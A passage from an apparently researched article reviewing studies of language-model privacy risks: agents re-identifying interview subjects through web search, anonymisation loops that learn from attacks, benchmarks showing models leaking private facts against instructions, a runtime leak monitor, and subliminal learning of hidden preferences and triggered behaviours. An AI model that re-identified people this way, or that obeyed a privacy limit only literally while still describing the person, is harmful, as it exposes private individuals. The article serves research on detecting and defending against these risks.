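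For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced open web search with a fixed list of candidates. One model summarised each person's posts, a search program shortlisted similar profiles, and further models picked the best match and rated their confidence in it. Matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts this way gave 68% recall at 90% precision with 1,000 candidates, and 55% with 89,000. A version of the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on Netflix ratings reached 0.1% recall at the same precision, largely because it needs structured data and these profiles were prose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that even on Netflix data, model agents recovered 79.2% of identities in the sparsest version of the problem, compared with 56.0% for classical matching.

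People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for people who are. They expect precision to carry over to other users. That is harder to accept, because in the main tests every target had a match on the list, and a real attacker can't count on that. The nephrologist may have no public profile at all. They give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of targets who have a match, T the share of those whom the attack identifies correctly, and W the share of those to whom it gives a wrong name. Let F be the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

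precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 60% and both W and F are 5%. If every target has a match, precision is 92%. If only one in ten does, precision falls to 55%, even though the attack finds those who have a match just as often.

An attacker can respond by answering only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues tested an attack on Reddit histories that they had split in two. They estimate that it could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, the attack would then have to name somebody for at most about one in a million people without a match. They tested only 5,000 such people, too few to measure a rate that low, so the experiment can't confirm the estimate.

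### AgentDoxx, a test with known subjects

Nobody has confirmed the identities in the Anthropic interviews, and forum profiles are a different kind of text from interviews. Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews for *AGENTDOXX* to avoid both problems. They started with people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real names and linked to pages about themselves. A model extracted facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, with instructions to describe employers and publications indirectly. Reviewers checked the interviews that two other models had flagged, and names of people were removed before the attacks began.

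The attacked text is therefore model-written prose about real people, so this test is closer than most to a model summarising an interview. About 31% of the extracted facts appeared explicitly in the interviews and another 22% indirectly. Human judges who saw these interviews alongside real ones from Anthropic told them apart 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of model and settings, 11 with web search and four without. They blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best combinations included the right name in their list of candidates for 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. An attacker would still have had to choose among the candidates.

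Some of this success didn't depend on search. With search turned off, three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. Wen and Li also reran Kimi K3's interviews without search, and it still identified 81% of the subjects whose names it had originally searched for before they appeared in any result, compared with 25% of those whose names it had searched for only after seeing them in the results. So blocking the web would prevent most of the identifications where the model found the name through search, but few of those where it recalled the name.

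Search limited the attackers more than reasoning did. When the right name appeared in their results, they identified the person 91% of the time on average, but even the most successful searcher retrieved the name for only 53% of interviews. The subject of a text can therefore become easier to identify when a new web page appears or a search engine changes its ranking.

The subjects' occupations also made a large difference. Counting only confident answers, attackers identified an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research area and publications are all in public indexes and together may fit only one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. The nephrologist's risk is probably somewhere between theirs, but nobody has measured it. Wen and Li warn against treating these figures as risks for the general population, because everyone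 in the set had chosen to discuss their work publicly.

### How far to trust an attacker's confidence

The attackers rated their confidence in each name from very low to very high. For six of the search-enabled attackers, 18% to 45% of all names offered were right, but among names they marked "high" or "very high", 89% to 97% were right. An attacker working through thousands of interviews could therefore discard the less confident guesses and act on the rest with little checking, so overall accuracy understates the threat.

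However, the labels don't mean the same thing for every model. For those six attackers, precision was 7 to 22 percentage points lower at "high" than at "very high". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "very high" names were right but only 44% of the "high" ones. Someone who found "high" reliable enough with one model and then switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro would be accepting mostly wrong names at that level.

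A model's confidence ratings can also change meaning when it loses a tool. Without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave fewer confident answers, as they should. Kimi K3's share fell from 39% of interviews to 12%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 35% to 6%, while more than 93% of their confident names were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash offered far fewer names without search, 440 instead of 2,087, but marked 60.5% of them as high-confidence instead of 14.9%. It therefore gave roughly 270 confident names without its main source of evidence, nearly as many as the 310 it gave with search. The precision of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%.

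More reasoning made GPT-5 Mini more reliable. At its lowest reasoning setting, 44% of the names it gave confidently were right, compared with 69% at a high setting. GPT-5.6 Terra was already right about 94% of the time, and extra reasoning let it give confident answers on more interviews without losing precision.

These labels are calibrated only in the sense that someone with known cases can work out how often guesses with each label are correct. That frequency applies only to a particular model with particular tools, so any guarantee based on an attacker's scores has to keep both fixed. A publisher also has less reason than an attacker to ignore weak guesses, because a stranger may pass over the nephrologist's name if it is labelled "low", but a former colleague could recognise it at once.

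### Why one attacker is not enough

Wen and Li next tested several methods of protecting the interviews, using 143 texts and 12 attackers, 11 of them with search. They chose only texts whose subject at least one of the 12 had already identified. The success rates are therefore high by design, and comparing the methods is more informative than any single rate.

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average success | Best single attacker |
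|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names, places and similar entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entities masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Risky passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Risky passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking entities did little because the interviews contained few of them. What gave people away was ordinary phrasing, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a period of years. To find the risky passages, Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, which showed what the attackers had searched for and what they had found. (An instruction telling the attackers not to identify anyone lowered average success further, but a real attacker would simply leave it out.)

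Replacing facts in the interview with plausible false ones protected people best on average. A program made the changes, much as an editor might move the nephrologist from Brisbane to Perth. It sometimes missed a passage that repeated the original fact, and several attackers noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the right candidate. The method also makes the text unsuitable for many purposes, since a reader studying how doctors move between cities would be misled.

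The average of 34% understates how many people could still be identified. Kimi K3, the best attacker, identified 81 of the 143 people despite the false details. Together, the attackers identified 99, or 69%. A publisher who tested only with Kimi K3 would therefore have passed 18 texts whose subjects another model identified. GPT-5.6 Terra at its lowest reasoning setting performed close to the average and identified 49 people, so a publisher relying on it would have missed 50 of the 99.

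For masked entities, Wen and Li state that at least one attacker succeeded on 85.3% of texts, but they report the same figure, 122 of 143, for Kimi K3 alone. The combined figure can't be lower than Kimi K3's, and the two would be equal only if the other eleven attackers found nobody whom Kimi K3 missed. They did find such people after false details were added, so the true combined figure for masked entities is probably higher, and 85.3% is best treated as a minimum.

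### Anonymisers that learn from an attack

An attack can also help to repair a text, because it shows which details gave the person away. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built this into a loop:

1. One model reads the text and tries to infer the author's attributes, explaining which clues it used.
2. A second model rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues.
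3. The first model attacks the new version, and the process repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds.

They tested it by having a model rewrite comments by 426 real Reddit users. GPT-4 could infer 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop. Much of the gain came from the attacker's feedback. Five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 without that feedback protected the comments less well than two rounds with it.

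The loop hid precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred the right city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still inferred the right country 46% of the time. Some of the correct answers may be guesses that have little to do with the text. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about lipstick that no longer mentioned the writer's sex, but the model still correctly guessed "female". As in the census dispute, the results need to be compared with how often simple guessing would be right.

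The loop also protects only the eight attributes on its list. None of them covers a research topic, an unusual tool or the subject of a thesis, which are the clues that led Li to the scientists. AURA, a system presented by Li, Wen and Li (2026) in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, extends the list for each text. A model with web search first attacks the original interview, and another model turns the clues it used into extra attributes to hide. The attack-and-rewrite loop then runs with the longer list, and AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. It writes several replacements for only those passages and picks the version that leaks least, breaking ties by how much useful content each version keeps.

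Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that a web-search agent had linked to a person or a small group. Experts had checked the links, but the participants had not confirmed them. Three models then tried to identify the participants from the rewritten interviews. The table shows how many they identified and the share of useful content kept. To measure content, a model looked for pairs of facts, one about the person and one about their use of AI, and counted a pair only if both survived.

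| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a tool that masks entities | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
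| AURA, extended list (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, extended list (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

With the same eight attributes and the same model, AURA protected people about as well as the older loop and kept somewhat more of the content. Most of AURA's extra protection came from its longer list of attributes. That protection doesn't seem to depend on testing with the same model that drew up the list, because DeepSeek drew up the list for the Qwen version and all three attackers were new to it. Private word replacement at ε = 10 stopped every attack by turning the interviews into nonsense.

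The two single-rewrite rows are a warning for anyone who plans to ask a chatbot to anonymize a transcript. The attackers identified about twice as many people from texts rewritten under the detailed instructions as from those rewritten under the brief ones. The detailed instructions listed what to hide, but they also asked the model to keep everything else as intact as possible.

### What a failed attack leaves open

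Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody in the interviews that AURA had rewritten using GPT-4.1 and the extended list, but GPT-5.4-mini identified six people from the same texts and GPT-5.1 identified four. A publisher who tested only with Gemini 3 Flash would have seen a perfect result and missed the six to ten people the other two models identified, depending on how much their successes overlapped.

A confirmed identification proves that a text exposes its subject to an attacker with the same tools, even if other attackers fail. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the text is safe, because another attacker might succeed. Xin and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which they describe as a lower bound on what leaks. They say a bad score shows a privacy failure, but a good score doesn't show that the text is safe.

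As with hired testers, zero successes out of 53 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 6.7%. Results can also change between runs. When Li and colleagues repeated Gemini 3 Flash's attacks on 17 rewritten interviews on the same day, the outcome changed for two of them. Testing each text several times with several models would catch more of the exposed people, but it would still only cover attackers who rely on public information, not the nephrologist's colleagues.

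An attempt to identify a subject can also fail now and succeed later, as more information is published. In the seventh case that Li examined, the model was very confident, but Li didn't count the match because the scientist's main project was apparently still under review. The search had turned up earlier papers by a very similar group of authors, using related methods. The same attack on the same interview may succeed once a journal publishes the paper on the main project.

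## What models disclose while carrying out a task

The attackers in those tests worked on finished text. But while carrying out an ordinary request, a model can also disclose private facts it has been given, because some of them would help with the task. Researchers can test this fairly cleanly by inventing a person, setting a rule about what to withhold, and checking whether the model's answer follows it.

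### A country but not a city

In their benchmark, PDC-Bench, Fujita and colleagues gave each of eleven models 16,105 such jobs. Each job has an invented profile, a task and usually a limit on how much detail the answer may give about one attribute. In the San Francisco example, the profile belongs to a product manager who grew up in the city. The task is to summarise the person's career in three bullet points, and under the limit the answer may name the country but not the state or city.

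Another model then judges the answer without access to the profile, the task or the limit. It reports the most specific location that a reader could work out from the answer alone. A program looks up that location in a tree that runs from North America through the United States and California to San Francisco. Anything more specific than "United States" breaks the limit. A mention of the Bay Area counts as California, because the area contains other cities. Similar trees cover age, occupation, and race and ethnicity.

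The models broke the limit in 10.0% of the answers where a violation was possible with GPT-4o as the judge, and in 13.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. By GPT-4o's count, 62% of the violations were semantic leakage, like "California" in the example. Llama-3.1-70B broke the limit least often (6.5%) and GPT-4o-mini most often (13.2%). GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and the Qwen models with reasoning switched off, so some of these models can probably do better.

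In 82% of the violations, the answer implied the fact instead of stating it. One profile belonged to a special-education teacher, and the limit banned all information about occupation, but the model wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs".

The violation rate depends on how much inference the judge counts. It is 1.9% if the judge counts only what an answer states or strictly implies, and 10.0% if it also counts inferences from facts such as the length of a career. It rises to 19.9% if the judge also counts guesses based on stereotypes, such as guessing someone's origin from their name. The 1.9% figure surely understates disclosure risk, since the attacker that inferred Melbourne from a "hook turn" didn't need an explicit statement.

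None of these figures measures how often people are identified. The occupation tree puts cardiologists and general practitioners at the same depth, although most towns have far fewer cardiologists. Each test also limits only one attribute, so a summary of the nephrologist's interview could meet separate limits on her age, job and city and still fit only two or three women.

### When the task needs the forbidden fact

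Fujita and colleagues paired each answer given under a limit with the same model's answer to the same task without one. In 51,122 pairs, the answer without a limit was too specific, and adding the limit brought 81.7% of these into compliance. About half of the remaining answers were exactly as specific as before, and nearly all the others were vaguer but still too specific.

The failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Under a complete ban on occupational information, models broke the limit 0.2% of the time when recommending productivity habits and 68.7% of the time when describing someone's professional background. The second task is nearly impossible under that ban, and a careful assistant would point this out. When a task called for restricted information, only 1.6% of outputs mentioned the conflict. Usually the models did the task and disclosed the information.

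A research group can give a model such contradictory instructions without noticing. If it wants useful summaries of doctors' working lives but also wants to hide who the doctors are, it is asking for much the same thing. Partial limits can cause the same trouble. For the same profiles, models broke the limit 15.7% of the time when they could describe the general type of role, 24.6% when they could give only the field, and 35.6% when they could give only the sector. It is hard to say much about a cardiologist's career without being more specific than "healthcare".

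Models' answers also disclosed more when the prompt allowed specific details. On tasks that didn't need the attribute, 38.0% of answers revealed something about it when the prompt didn't mention such details, and 75.0% did when the prompt allowed them "where relevant". A developer who adds such a line to make answers less vague may therefore get a lot of disclosure that the task doesn't need.

Some leaks came from quoting the source text. One model was asked to suggest edits to a profile without mentioning age. Its replacement sentence left age out, but just above it the model quoted the original, in which the writer gives his age as 40. A developer who checked only the replacement sentence would have missed the leak.

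The same prompt can produce a clean answer on one run and a violation on the next. Fujita and colleagues ran 1,000 of the jobs five times each on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The overall violation rates hardly changed between runs, but the verdict changed at least once for 24.8% of the jobs with Llama and 13.7% with Qwen. A publisher who tests a prompt once and then regenerates the text needs to check the new version.

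### Detecting a leak that the text doesn't spell out

Searching an answer for the private value, the obvious automatic check, missed 81.5% of the violations that the GPT-4o judge found and 84.7% of those that Sonnet 5 found. A looser search, which required just over half of the value's words in the right order, still missed 54.0% and 59.8%. These percentages depend on the judges' verdicts being correct, so Fujita and colleagues also compared the methods with human labels on 289 answers, 24 of which were labeled as violations.

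A judge that cleared all 289 answers would be right 92% of the time and useless. The comparison therefore used F1, which combines precision and recall. If a method finds TP real violations, raises FP false alarms and misses FN violations, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The score runs from 0 to 100% and gives no credit for clearing harmless answers.

| Method | F1 with GPT-4o | F1 with Sonnet 5 |
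|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact value | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Looser word matching | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| Model names the most specific value it can infer | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Same, with the value compared against the limit | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Structured procedure | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Simply asking a model what it could infer was no better than searching for the words. The structured procedure adds detailed rules and a more careful way of placing each answer in the tree. One rule, for example, is that a 15-year career doesn't establish which decade of life someone is in. The experiment changed the instructions and the placement method together, so it can't show which one helped.

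Even the GPT-4o version, which scored better, disagreed with the human labels on about 21 of the 289 answers. That count and its F1 score together imply that it found 14 of the 24 violations, missed 10 and raised 11 false alarms. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so the benchmark's overall violation rate can be about right, but that doesn't help a publisher who has to decide about one text.

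These figures are rough because they rest on only 24 violations. The 95% interval for the improvement over the unaided GPT-4o runs from 13 to 50 points. The human labels are also an imperfect standard. On ten answers that all eight annotators labelled, pairs of annotators agreed only 57% of the time on the level that a reader could infer, so even an excellent judge would not score close to 100%.

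### What models answer and what they do

A more basic question is whether a model that leaks information can identify the disclosure as inappropriate. Tests of this usually start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her landlord.

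The simplest level of ConfAIde, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), consists of questions about single kinds of information. The second level adds who would receive the information and for what purpose, and the third requires the model to keep track of who knows a secret. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.8 with people's privacy expectations at the simplest level and 0.1 at the third. At the hardest level, models summarise meetings and list action items.

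*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared what models say about sharing information with what they do. It tested models on 493 situations in which sharing certain information would break a privacy norm, and presented each situation in two ways. One version asked the model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. In the other, the model acted as an assistant with access to tools and had to write the final email or message. For example, John's calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a job, and the assistant has to write to his manager.

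GPT-4 and the other closed models did well on the questions about whether a disclosure was acceptable. When writing messages, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.7%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The researchers deliberately built situations likely to cause leaks, so these aren't everyday rates. The good scores on the questions are also limited evidence that the models understood the situations, because the right answer was always "no" and a model that objected to every disclosure would have scored perfectly.

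In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by making the same fact necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. They invented ten people with about 147 stored facts each and had models write messages on their behalf to landlords, banks and employers. A fact counted as leaked if a model revealed it inappropriately at least once across all the tasks, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the facts, GPT-5 25.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. One message told a financial aid office the date a man's blood-pressure medication had increased.

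These percentages aren't comparable with the 10% in PDC-Bench, because they rise with the number of tasks and attempts. GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only with five attempts at each task. The percentages are also conservative in one respect, since the judge counted a fact only if the message explicitly stated its entire value. By that standard, neither "California" nor the special-education teacher's duties would count.

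GPT-4o's leak figure is low partly because it wrote less. Its messages included only 43.9% of the facts that the tasks required, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less, but it also included fewer of the necessary facts. Reasoning was more promising, because a version of Qwen-3 30B that reasoned before answering leaked less than one that didn't and included almost as many of the necessary facts.

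CIMemories also allows a comparison between GPT-5's answers and its actions, though the paper doesn't highlight it. To label which facts were inappropriate for which tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 answer as three people with different attitudes to privacy, ten times each, and kept only the labels on which every answer agreed. A quarter of the facts that GPT-5 had consistently classed as inappropriate still appeared at least once in messages it wrote. The writing prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for a complete message and told the model to consider the stored facts.

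Training can make models disclose less or more. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept a small Qwen3 model's leaks on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that further training for helpfulness can make a model disclose more, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A privacy test is therefore weak evidence about a model that has since been retrained, even for a harmless purpose.

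### Withholding the name but describing the person

Wen and Li found that a model can obey a privacy instruction literally and still disclose a great deal. They told their attackers not to identify anyone, and collected 1,716 responses from the same 12 attackers and 143 interviews as in their tests of protected texts. With the instruction, the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%.

The instruction worked much better on some models than on others. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139 of the 143 interviews. Llama's success rate even rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%.

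In 58% of the 989 responses that withheld the person's name, the model still described the person in substance, with details such as occupation, employer and field of research. In one response, the model replaced the name with a note that it was withholding the identity, but then gave details that anyone could enter into a search engine: a research fellowship in biochemical engineering, the names of two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship.

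In 37% of the 989 responses, the model had retrieved the person's name during its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the correct name in an answer, but the name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. In one case, a model put the person's real name into two search queries, received eight pages containing it, and then returned an empty list of candidates. The search service had still received the name, and a developer who keeps the agent's records would have it too.

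Under the instruction, neither GPT-5.6 Terra nor Gemini 3.1 Pro named anyone. Terra usually returned nothing, while Gemini described the identifying evidence in nearly every response where it withheld the name. An answer like Gemini's would be about as bad for the nephrologist as printing her name, because readers can identify her from the description.

### Interrupting a leak as it happens

Instructions rely on the model to restrain itself, and checking a finished answer delays it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, propose a system called Self-Sanitize that monitors a model while it writes:

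1. As the model produces each token, a small classifier reads the activity in one of the model's later layers and estimates the probability that the response is leaking private information.
2. Software averages these estimates over the last few tokens, so that one odd reading doesn't interrupt the response.
3. The software also holds back the most recent tokens from the user. If the average exceeds a threshold, it deletes them.
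4. It then inserts a repair instruction into the conversation, and the model continues from the last words that the user has seen.

The classifier was about 97% accurate and, for most models, detected a leak within ten tokens. Fu and colleagues tested the whole system on four open models with three kinds of malicious requests. The table shows average results alongside those of Self-Defend, an older method that uses a second copy of the model as a reviewer.

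| Measure | No defence | Self-Defend | Self-Sanitize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with private examples in the prompt | 48.3 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Personal attributes correctly inferred from comments | 45.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Details recovered from an earlier conversation | 28.8% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| General ability (MT-Bench, 1 to 10) | 7.05 | 5.17 | 7.04 |

Self-Sanitize increased computation by only 2% and the delay before the first word by 8%. The score on a separate test of learning from examples in the prompt fell slightly, from 43.4 to 42.0. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model don't have.

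The classifier may be detecting compliance with a suspicious request rather than the leak itself, since somebody was asking for private information in these tests. It might therefore miss a leak in a summary of a doctor's interview, where the request isn't suspicious. Harmless answers would also far outnumber leaks in ordinary use. If the 97% applied equally to leaks and harmless answers, and 1% of answers leaked, only about one alarm in four would be genuine.

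Quasi-identifiers cause a further problem for any system that shows text as it generates it. "A nephrologist" and "in Brisbane" are harmless until "moved from Ireland" narrows the group to two or three women. By then the user has seen the first two details, and the system can delete only the last. That may be enough, but a system that could revise the whole summary might instead keep Ireland and remove the city.

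A developer can also keep unnecessary facts from the model that writes the answer. *HEAMS* (2026) used 729 tasks to test several ways of giving a model stored personal facts. When the model was given all the facts, it leaked 50.8% of those it should have withheld. With a memory system called MilaMem, it leaked 35.3%. Adding a gate that retrieves a fact only if the task needs it reduced this to 16.7%. With the gate, 46.0% of answers were helpful and leaked nothing, compared with 30.9% without it. For a model with no stored facts, the share was 33.2%, higher than for any memory system without the gate.

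### Poor judgement or a failure to apply it

Asking a model to check its answer in a separate step might catch most leaks if the model can tell that a disclosure is wrong but doesn't take this into account as it writes. The check won't help much if the model can't tell in the first place. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to distinguish these two cases.

One study tested models in 562 invented workplace group chats, in which an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes from that person's private conversations. For example, if the notes mention a chronic illness and a wish to avoid extra work, a good reply turns down an extra shift without giving the reason. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49.0% of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.1%, while five smaller open models leaked in 58% to 69%.

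For 200 of the chats, Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked each model four questions of increasing difficulty: who is in the conversation, who already knows the secret, whether a particular person should learn it, and whether the whole group should. They attributed each leak to the easiest question the model got wrong about the same chat. Most of the Llama models' leaks came with a wrong answer about who was in the conversation. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, most leaks came with a wrong answer to only the last question or with no wrong answer. Ruzzetti and colleagues interpret the leaks with no wrong answer as a gap between knowledge and action.

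That interpretation is plausible, but asking a model about a secret also alerts it that there is a secret to consider, and nothing in the chat itself does this. A model might judge correctly whenever someone points to the sensitive fact, yet not notice that fact while working out a shift rota.

The results with defences support the idea that strong models often fail to use judgement they have. PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes a model work through the privacy question step by step before replying, reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 49.0% to 12.9%. Because the model was the same, about three quarters of its leaks can't have come from an inability to recognise them. The share of replies that used any helpful information from the notes also fell, from 82.0% to 71.9%. Qwen3 4B's leaks fell much less, from 58.2% to 39.5%, which suggests that its judgement was already weaker.

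A model can recognise most of the secrets in these chats, such as an illness or someone's immigration status, if it looks for them. Indirect leaks are harder to detect. In PDC-Bench, GPT-4o and Sonnet 5 only had to say what a reader could infer, and without detailed rules they detected violations no better than a word search. A second look would probably catch the nephrologist's treatment for burnout, but it is much less likely to catch a description of her work that could fit only one hospital in Brisbane.

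## Disclosures that cannot be seen in a single output

A judge can't detect some disclosures by reading a single output, however carefully, because the revealing pattern is spread over many outputs or depends on data that the judge never sees. A judge with a directory of Brisbane's hospitals could catch a description that fits only one of them, but would still miss these disclosures.

### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

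Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the strangest example, which they called subliminal learning. The standard experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
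4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on lists from a model without the instruction.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other preferences, including preferences for politicians. A Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that favoured him. The lists disclose the teacher's preference because anyone who trains a student on them can discover it by questioning the student.

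Skills and conditional behaviors can pass from teacher to student this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on lists of numbers, replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. None of these experiments transferred a private fact about a person, such as a medical diagnosis, so the danger to individuals is still hypothetical.

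The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, LoRA being the usual method for training such adapters. Feng and colleagues' results contradict that, because adjusting all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when they used 500,000 lists.

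Nief and colleagues also found that one student named wolves 50.4% of the time with its standard opening instructions but only 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who left out those instructions would have seen almost no change. The effect also varies between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in a Ministral model, and some Qwen students named their teacher's animal less often than the controls did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that testing a student only for its teacher's trait can miss changes in other traits.

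### How much the two models must share

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A language model can be compared to a machine with thousands of dials, one of which happens to affect both how often it mentions owls and how often it writes the number 87. Turning up that dial to get more owls also produces more 87s. Someone who adjusts an identical machine to match the 87s will probably turn the same dial and get more owls too. In a machine with different wiring, the dial that controls 87s may not affect owls. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found some support for this account.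 They added random noise to a model's weights, which should create more accidental connections, and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

A shared starting point helps subliminal learning a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that had a stronger preference for the target animal after training than every control student, and measured how much the preference had grown in those students.

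| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column covers only students in which the transfer clearly worked, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller. There were exceptions, though, and the largest gain in the bottom row was 61.1 points.

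Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on the text it wrote. The preference then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. The probabilities can reveal the preference more directly because they cover animal names that never appear in the text. A company that publishes token probabilities with its model's answers may therefore disclose more than if it published only the answers.

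### Looking for the trait in the data

Cloud and colleagues had other language models read the number lists, and also gave a model the lists as examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither method could identify the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues tried using a simple statistical classifier to tell lists by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

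An edge that small is useless for judging one list, but if it is real, it could add up over 10,000 lists. Tang and colleagues have evidence that some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They generated artificial lists by drawing each number at random, using the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's replies. These lists preserved nothing else about what the teacher wrote, but in three Pythia models they produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In four OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal in those models must lie elsewhere. To notice the frequencies, a judge would need a large collection of the teacher's lists and a similar one from the same model without the instruction.

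Attempts to detect the trait in number lists failed, but such traits can be detected in some other model-written data. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests in prose, and researchers remove any answer that mentions its preference. Feng and colleagues say later investigation found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, and that people and language models can often identify them.

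Training a model on the data and examining what changed seems more promising than reading the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a narrow topic leaves signs of that topic in a model's internal activity. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, go further and look for an unknown trait. They have one teacher model produce datasets for several different tasks, train a copy of the base model on each, and record how the weights change. Each task needs different skills, but the teacher's trait should push the weights in about the same direction every time.

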